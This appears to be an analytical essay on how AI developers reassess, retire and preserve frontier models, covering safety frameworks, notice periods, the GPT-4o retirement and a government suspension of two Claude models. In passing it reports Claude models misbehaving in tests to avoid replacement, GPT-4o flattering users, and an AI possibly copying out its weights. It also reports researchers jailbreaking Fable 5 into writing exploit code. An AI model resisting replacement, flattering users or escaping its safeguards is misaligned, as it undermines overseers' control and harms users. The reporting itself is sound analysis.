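From October 2024, earlier versions of the policy required Anthropic to repeat its full assessment after either a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (the computation used in training multiplied by gains in efficiency) or six months of improvements made since the original training. Doubling both the computation and its efficiency would have met the first condition. The second condition had been set at three months until Anthropic completed one round of tests three days late. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) argues that the extra days produced better tests and that a longer interval would avoid rushed ones. The argument is reasonable, but a longer interval also leaves more time for outside conditions to change unnoticed.

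OpenAI's framework applies to any new or updated deployment that might plausibly reach a dangerous level of capability not covered by an existing safeguards report. It has no fixed interval. A significant change in how people can use an existing model can also count, such as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features. Of the three frameworks, this one has the clearest trigger for new capabilities. OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected.

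Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model, though low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers, may be exempt. A later version needs another full assessment only if it both has meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance and Google DeepMind believes that the gain could undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The company usually checks for such gains after each round of further training.

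| Trigger | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Every 3–6 months | None | Periodic, but only for models able to evade basic oversight |
| Compute | None now | None | None |
| Capability | Significantly more capable models | New frontier models, and updates with unexpectedly large gains | New frontier models, and versions that meet both conditions |
| New tools or access | No separate trigger | Significant changes in deployment | No separate trigger |
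| Incidents | No separate trigger | Review if safeguards seem to be failing | Possible update to the assessment |
| Models already deployed | All public models, in every report | When their conditions of use change significantly | Through monitoring after release |

Anthropic covers deployed models most fully, but if something changes the day after one report's cutoff, the next report may not appear for another seven months. OpenAI's trigger for new features could work much faster if somebody recognises the change as significant.

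Most of these triggers depend on capability, but a successor can be less safe without being more capable. Suppose a new version of Gemini is no better at any task but much easier to jailbreak. It would not meet the first of Google DeepMind's two conditions, so the framework would not require a new capability assessment. The company might still find the problem through its other tests or its monitoring after release. The April 2025 GPT-4o update would probably not have triggered a new assessment under any of the three frameworks, because flattery is not one of the dangers they cover.

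The companies also decide what counts as "significant" or "material". The newsletter article *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new version an improvement but criticises it for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. That criticism also applies to much of the other two frameworks, although Anthropic now requires outside review of some reports on its most capable models.

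A framework can also become outdated. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites two developments from the summer of 2026: a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence that OpenAI's unreleased model Astra had reached the highest danger level for hacking. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI suspended some training and said on August 18 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version had anticipated another update before any model reached the highest level, but two weeks after the announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level under the framework.

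### Duties in Europe and California

Two laws now require some developers to revisit their assessments. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that these laws build partly on the companies' own frameworks. This helps explain why the laws' triggers resemble those in the frameworks.

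OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026, describes how it intends to meet both. For models subject to the EU rules, OpenAI will carry out a new risk assessment and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the basis for accepting the risks. It gives three examples:

- further training materially changes the model's capabilities;
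- new uses, or new connections to OpenAI's other systems, materially increase the risk;
- a serious incident occurs.

This covers both ways for an approval to lapse, and it applies to models already in use. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting the risk might no longer hold, which is a useful practice for any approval. If the reasons include "no public tool lets this model complete a network attack", the appearance of such a tool is an obvious reason to test again.

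Every six months, OpenAI will also decide whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It will consider an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the code's test for being about as safe as a reference model, or safer.

The first exception depends on how OpenAI measures capability. A check limited to further training would miss gains from better scaffolds and larger budgets, though OpenAI says it treats any one-time measurement as a lower bound on what a model can do. The second exception is harder to justify if the old model stays on sale, because releasing a successor does not reduce the old model's risks. An older model that is no longer among the most capable gets no six-month check, so a new assessment depends on someone noticing that conditions have changed.

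SB 53 mainly responds to changes in the model. It requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The law addresses changed conditions through the duty to report critical safety incidents and through reviews of the developer's whole framework, which OpenAI promises to conduct at least once every 12 months.

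Like the companies' frameworks, these rules concern very large harms. OpenAI defines the risks covered to include a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A new assessment under either law will not help a customer whose assistant begins to give worse tax advice.

### Could a general-purpose model have a change plan?

The developer of a chat assistant could use an FDA-style plan to get advance approval for a few routine changes, such as updating a filter, moving the model to cheaper chips or continuing its training on recent news. Each change would have its own tests and limits. Any other change, such as adding a new tool, would need a full assessment. Nobody can list everything that people will use the assistant for, but the plan has to list changes, and the developer knows which changes it is making.

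Parts of this system already exist. Google DeepMind has a test for whether a new version needs reassessment, and OpenAI reuses reports on safeguards when a new deployment raises no new dangers. A formal plan would let reviewers spend their time on major changes. They could hardly review Cursor's coding model in full every five hours, but they could approve the tests each version must pass.

Setting limits in advance also makes it harder to explain away a bad result. If OpenAI had agreed before the GPT-4o update that testers' unresolved doubts would stop a release, it would have had to investigate those doubts, no matter how good the users' ratings were.

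The same update is also the best argument against a plan, because none of OpenAI's release tests measured flattery, and a plan written a month earlier would probably have had the same gap. The maker of the intensive-care model knows what to measure because the device has one intended use and a definable group of patients, while a chat assistant has no such group to sample from.

Suppose people use an assistant in 1,000 different ways, an update does serious harm in five of them, and under the plan the developer tests 100 of the uses, chosen at random. The chance that the tests miss all five is about 0.9⁵, or 59%. Adding tests makes it more likely that the developer will find the harm, but it also creates more false alarms. If each of the 100 tests has a 5% chance of failing by luck, a harmless update will fail five on average, and the developer will need a rule for deciding which failures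 to ignore. Developers choose their tests better than at random, but they can't design a test for a problem they haven't thought of.

Who approves the plan also matters. A device maker needs the FDA's authorisation, whereas an AI company can rewrite its own framework. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Many of the revisions were small, but the one in February 2026 was substantial. According to GovAI, the original policy had committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In the new version, Anthropic says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, and it promises to delay development only in certain competitive situations. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on. Anthropic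 argues that if one company paused, the least careful developers could end up setting the pace. Even if that argument is right, a plan that its author can change under pressure offers much less assurance than one that needs somebody else's consent.

Customers can use change plans more easily because they can list their own uses. The letter-sorting company could agree internally to accept any new snapshot that misdirects no more letters than the current one, within a stated margin, and resists a new set of hidden instructions. Adding a department name would need only a quick check, but allowing the model to issue refunds would need a new approval, even if the model stayed the same. The company should also rerun its tests regularly when it has changed nothing, because Anthropic can change the safety classifiers around a fixed model.

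The case against letting a developer's plan cover every update is strong, because the most damaging surprises come from effects nobody thought to test. A narrow plan is more defensible. For example, updating a filter that can only block answers might cause needless refusals or let some attacks through, but it can't teach the model a new skill or make it flatter people. Even then, someone outside the company should have to agree to changes in the plan, and the approval should expire after a fixed period, perhaps six months, so that the tests have to be updated for new attacks and tools.

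## Retirement: grounds, notice and costs

A customer can keep renewing its own approval of a model, but the supplier decides how long the model stays available. When the supplier ends access, customers have to move to another model even if the old one still suits them best. The disruption depends on the supplier's reason and how much notice it gives.

### Deprecation, retirement, withdrawal and deletion

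Four terms are easy to confuse.

- Deprecation is the announcement that a model will retire. The model keeps working until the stated date.
- Retirement is the planned end of a model's availability. Anthropic lists such a model as "retired" and OpenAI lists it as "shutdown".
- Withdrawal is removal at short notice for a safety, legal or government reason. Neither company's list of lifecycle states includes it.
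- Deletion destroys the model's parameters. Retirement does not require this, since the parameters can stay in storage.

The companies do not always keep to these meanings. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, a help page, says GPT-4o was "deprecated" in ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, although most users lost access to it that day. A company can also retire a model from only one product. Developers can still use GPT-4o until January 2027 through OpenAI's API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

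### Which grounds are staleness

A supplier may retire a model because it performs badly, behaves unsafely, has few users, or runs on chips that newer models need.

A model that performs poorly or behaves unsafely is stale only if the operator could obtain one that does better. If every available model has the same fault, the operator should stop using them for that task.

Low use is weak evidence of staleness. People may have left because they found something better, or because the supplier made another model the default.

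Anthropic attributes its model retirements to serving capacity, which is unrelated to how well a model works. OpenAI gave a similar reason in 2026 when it told developers that it would shut down 29 models. In its email, reproduced in the forum thread *Deprecation notice*, OpenAI said it aimed to improve reliability and simplify the choice of model. One developer replied that this was not a good enough reason to remove models that people had relied on for years.

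Low use and capacity are connected, because an old model costs money even when nobody is using it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that the supplier must keep the model compatible with its changing systems, and must either hold a server ready or make users wait while one starts. If the server costs 20 euros an hour, or 14,600 euros a month, each request costs 1.5 cents at a million requests a month and 1.46 euros at 10,000.

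A supplier can therefore have a sound reason to retire a model that is not stale for some customers. Even if Haiku 5.5 sorted letters no better than Haiku 4.5, the letter-sorting company would have to switch once Anthropic retired the older model.

### Notice periods and lifetimes

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models and three months for specialised variants and image models. Its preview models may get as little as two weeks. OpenAI may also retire a model sooner if safety or compliance requires it.

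The table gives the notice period and lifetime of several models in their makers' APIs. Lifetimes run from the date in the snapshot's name, which can be a few weeks before release.

| Model | Snapshot date | End of API access | Notice (days) | Lifetime (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | February 29, 2024 | January 5, 2026 | 189 | 22 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | March 7, 2024 | April 20, 2026 | 60 | 25 |
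| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February 19, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 114 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 5, 2025 | August 5, 2026 | 61 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 29, 2025 | November 30, 2026 | 61 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 1, 2025 | January 22, 2027 | 60 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | August 6, 2024 | January 14, 2027 | 92 | 29 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 14, 2025 | January 14, 2027 | 92 | 21 |
| GPT-5 | August 7, 2025 | December 11, 2026 | 183 | 16 |
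| GPT-5.1 | November 13, 2025 | April 1, 2027 | 182 | 17 |

Anthropic used to give more notice of retirements than it promised. It gave about six months in the first half of 2025, but only 60 to 62 days for every retirement date it has set since December 2025. Its models also stay in service for less time, down from about two years for the Claude 3 models to between 12 and 15 months for recent ones.

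A model's lifetime in a consumer app can be even shorter. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, about four months after its snapshot date, but will keep it in the API for another year.

Anthropic also publishes an earliest retirement date for each active model, usually one year after release. For Haiku 4.5 that date was October 15, 2026. Anthropic had not announced the model's retirement by early December, but the letter-sorting company could count on only 60 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice on December 5, it could retire Haiku 4.5 as early as February 3, 2027.

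### Three months instead of six

On October 14, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions would shut down on January 14, 2027. These look like generally available models, which should get six months' notice. OpenAI gives no reason on its page for the shorter period.

The exception for safety or compliance is one possible explanation, because plaintiffs in several lawsuits blame GPT-4o for deaths and mental health crises. But those lawsuits would not explain why GPT-4.1 and the mini versions got the same date. OpenAI has not abandoned the six-month rule either, since it gave GPT-5.1 six months' notice only two weeks earlier.

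A more likely explanation is that OpenAI is closing the service that lets customers fine-tune its models. Existing customers can start new training jobs only until January 6, 2027, eight days before the shutdown. A developer's July 2026 list in *Deprecation notice* marks four of the models that were then due to stay available as open to fine-tuning, and all four are in the October notice. The closure may explain the date, but it is not one of the exceptions in OpenAI's policy. Unless OpenAI has an unstated safety or compliance reason, it has broken its own rule. Someone complained in the title of an OpenAI Developer Forum thread that the shutdown came "without required notice", but the thread had no replies by mid-November.

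Customers with fine-tuned models have the most to lose, because those versions shut down with their base model. According to the same developer's list, OpenAI previously kept fine-tuned versions of one GPT-3.5 snapshot running for 25 months after their base model shut down. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer asks whether the money spent on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini was wasted, and another expects six months' notice before any shutdown. These customers still have their training examples, which they can use to fine-tune a model elsewhere or include in a new model's prompts, but either way they have to test the result from scratch.

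### How OpenAI retired GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. It was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. After protests, it restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised ample notice before any future retirement, according to Nairametrics (2026).

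Users who chose the restored model did not always get responses from it. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation.

OpenAI faced lawsuits over GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued in August 2025 and blamed the model's humanlike manner and tendency to flatter, Fortune (2025) reported. Seven more suits, filed in November on behalf of six adults and a teenager, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-4o too early despite internal warnings, according to a second Fortune report (2025). In February 2026, several of the cases were combined into one coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, according to the Tech Justice Law Project, which campaigns on such cases.

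On January 29, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. Its two main stated reasons were that newer models now offered the warmth and creative help users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The announcement did not mention the lawsuits OpenAI faced over GPT-4o. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026) presents the retirement as a response to those lawsuits, but that text is an AI-generated summary and weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

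The 0.1% figure understates GPT-4o's popularity among people who could use it, because only subscribers had access and they had to select it themselves. If 5% of ChatGPT's users were subscribers, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of subscribers. Even 0.1% was about 100,000 people a day, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

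Fifteen days is a short period to call "ample notice". Some business customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their custom assistants until April 3. Other users tried to rebuild the model on their own computers using the API. But on February 17 OpenAI also removed the API version that matched ChatGPT's, after giving developers about three months' notice, according to VentureBeat. The newest fixed snapshot still available dates from November 2024, so it lacks the later changes that ChatGPT users were used to. OpenAI shut down the original May 2024 snapshot in October 2026 and will shut down the last two in January.

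Whether GPT-4o was stale by February 2026 depends on the purpose. OpenAI had said that GPT-5 reduced unhealthy emotional reliance compared with GPT-4o, so a better model was available by that measure, but perhaps not for users who wanted GPT-4o's particular manner. If OpenAI's real reason for withdrawing GPT-4o from subscribers was safety, it is hard to see why it let developers build companion apps on the model through the API for another 11 months. Otherwise, OpenAI could have given subscribers more than two weeks' notice.

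Retirement did not end OpenAI's legal troubles. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 new complaints against the company in one week of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general, though these cover a wider range of alleged misconduct.

### What the protesters said they had lost

Two studies examined posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion or friend, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user who ran a creative business called the sudden loss a huge blow. Posts with complaints about losing the choice of model were more likely to mention users' rights. Lai argues that the forced change helped turn private grievances into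 a collective protest.

Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages from August 2025 to March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. About 23,000 gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or opposing the changes. Each post could count towards two reasons.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Style and quality of its responses | 30.6% |
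| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28.2% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11.4% |

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, disputes the popular claim that the newer models had lost their empathy. It suggests that users protested out of grief over a lost attachment. That may be true of many users, but it does not explain the complaints about disrupted work or the lack of choice.

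Neither study of posts can show how many people the retirement harmed, or how badly, because both covered only people who joined a public campaign, and a few of them wrote a great deal. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts, and Wu's came from 6,270 accounts that averaged about ten posts each. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes a clinical psychologist who expects most healthy users to cope but thinks some may grieve as they would for a friend.

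Users' attachment to a model can also be a reason to retire it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model good at emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. Their protests are then poor evidence that the model is good for them. But this is not a reason to ignore every complaint, because users would also protest the removal of a harmless and useful model.

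### Withdrawal by government order

In June 2026, two of Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, became unavailable without notice. Anthropic had released them on June 9. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was released only to selected partners working on cyber defence.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

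Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic found that much weaker models, including Haiku 4.5, could produce the same code.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It warns that applying this standard to every company would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent process set out in law. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a former White House adviser who called the directive "cartoonish" and a security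 researcher who thought Anthropic had invited it by advertising how dangerous its models were.

The government did not publish the order, so most of the public account comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing down the danger. The legal basis was probably the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The Commerce Department often uses this law to send companies private letters restricting exports to particular buyers, but it had never before used one to cut off all foreigners.

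Anthropic trained a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags harmless programming requests more often. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks its commitments or circumstances change, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

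The models were three days old and the repair was a new filter around the same model, so staleness was not the cause. For customers, the effect was worse than that of an ordinary retirement, because they had no time to test a replacement and did not know whether the models would return. Anyone who had just moved important work to Fable 5 lost access to it for 19 days. A customer can limit this risk by keeping a second model tested and ready, preferably from another supplier, since an order could cover all of one company's models.

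### What retirement costs customers and researchers

Retirement forces customers to pay for testing and switching on the supplier's timetable. In the earlier example, switching to Haiku 5.5 cost the letter-sorting company 3,000 euros and saved 200 euros a month. If the company had to switch every 14 months, it would spend about 214 euros a month on switching, slightly more than the 200 euros a month each upgrade saved.

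The suggested replacement may not last long either. Anthropic retired Haiku 3 in April 2026 and directs its users to Haiku 4.5, which it could retire less than ten months later. Sometimes the replacement is a different kind of product. Developers in *Deprecation notice* complained that OpenAI was directing users of a model that reads text aloud to one built for live conversation. In another thread on the forum, a game maker worried that losing an image model would spoil the game's visual identity.

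Consumer app users have no software to rewrite, but they may notice a change in familiar conversations. After February 2026, ChatGPT kept users' old GPT-4o conversations and continued them with newer models.

When a model is retired, researchers can no longer repeat experiments that used it. Wu classified the #keep4o posts with GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI will shut down in January 2027. After that, nobody will be able to rerun that step exactly through the standard API. Ford, Van Doren and Dix compared the safety of GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all of which will be gone from their makers' standard APIs by mid-January. Another team could check the original ratings but could not ask any of those models a new question.

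After a model is retired, its outputs are available only if someone saved them. In October 2026, a member of OpenAI's developer forum asked whether anyone had kept outputs from a GPT-3.5 snapshot that OpenAI had retired two years earlier. A month later, nobody had replied. Researchers who expect others to check their work should publish complete outputs with the prompts and settings, and include at least one model with downloadable weights, which no supplier can retire.

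### Keeping the weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) acknowledges these costs to users and researchers. It also notes that some Claude models misbehaved in tests to avoid being replaced and, more speculatively, that models might have interests that replacement would harm.

Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of any model it uses heavily in-house from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses, but it did not commit to acting on them. In a trial interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave mostly neutral answers about its retirement but asked for more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic then published a page of advice for those users.

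Storage is a small part of the cost of keeping a model available. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes and fits on one large hard drive. Running it for the public requires many expensive chips, so a promise to preserve the weights costs much less to keep than a promise of continued access.

Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on January 5, 2026. All paying users of its Claude app can still choose the model, and developers can apply for API access. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that many users loved the model and that researchers found it unusually interesting. In its retirement interviews, the model expressed interest in sharing essays, so the company gave it a newsletter. Staff review the essays but do not edit them. Anthropic does not promise similar treatment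 for later models.

Mowshowitz praises the commitments but notes that they last only as long as the company does, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the weights. He also agrees with critics who want outside interviewers, because a model's answers depend heavily on who asks and how. Anthropic itself calls the interviews an imperfect method. Willison, whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, strongly supports archiving weights but thinks the idea that a current model has preferences about its retirement is science fiction. Researchers' needs are enough to justify the archive even if models have no such preferences.

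Haggstrom raises a more serious objection in *On model weight preservation*. Keeping a model's weights could be reckless if the company discovers after release that the model can help people build biological weapons, because someone might steal the weights or an AI system might copy them out. He also argues that a company should never deploy an AI that it has to placate with promises.

The theft argument is a good reason to add an exception to Anthropic's promise. It is a weaker reason to delete dangerous models immediately, because investigators may need to run them to find out what went wrong. A commenter on Haggstrom's essay suggests keeping the weights offline in a secure facility for a limited time and then destroying them.

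### How long to keep serving an old model

Anthropic says that the cost of serving models rises roughly in proportion to their number. If a company releases models at a steady rate, then

number of models served = releases per month × lifetime in months.

Fifteen of the 16 active models on Anthropic's page came out between February and November 2026, or about 1.5 a month. With a lifetime of 14 months, Anthropic would be serving about 21 models at once. With 28 months, it would be 42. (Some of these share the same underlying model, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 do, so the true burden is smaller.)

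Customers would gain from the longer lifetime because they could switch half as often. A customer that spends 3,000 euros on each switch would save about 107 euros a month, and 10,000 such customers would save just over a million euros a month. Outsiders cannot tell whether that exceeds the cost of running another 21 models. Mowshowitz, who favours continued access, admits he does not know the cost to within a factor of ten. Suppliers know it, and could let customers decide by charging a higher price for old models. OpenAI already offers some developers dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, though only through its sales team.

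An old model also needs continued safety work. eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT* lists evaluation and safety monitoring among the burdens that each extra model adds. For example, the supplier has to test each new filter with every model it still serves.

The right length of access therefore depends on why the supplier is retiring the model. When the reason is capacity, slower service at a higher price is a reasonable compromise, and so is access on request, as with Opus 3. When a model is harming its users, the supplier should restrict it quickly, even though some will object. The supplier can still give researchers supervised access, since they need far less capacity than the public and are easier to monitor.

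GPT-4o is a difficult case because continued use and sudden loss might both have harmed the same people. A gradual retirement would probably have been better for them than either, with no new users, several months' notice, and help with the change. OpenAI had six months between restoring the model and removing it, but announced the removal date only in the last two weeks.

Suppliers can also help customers by publishing an earliest retirement date on the day they release a model, as Anthropic does. This requires little of the supplier and lets customers budget for the next switch before they build anything on the model.
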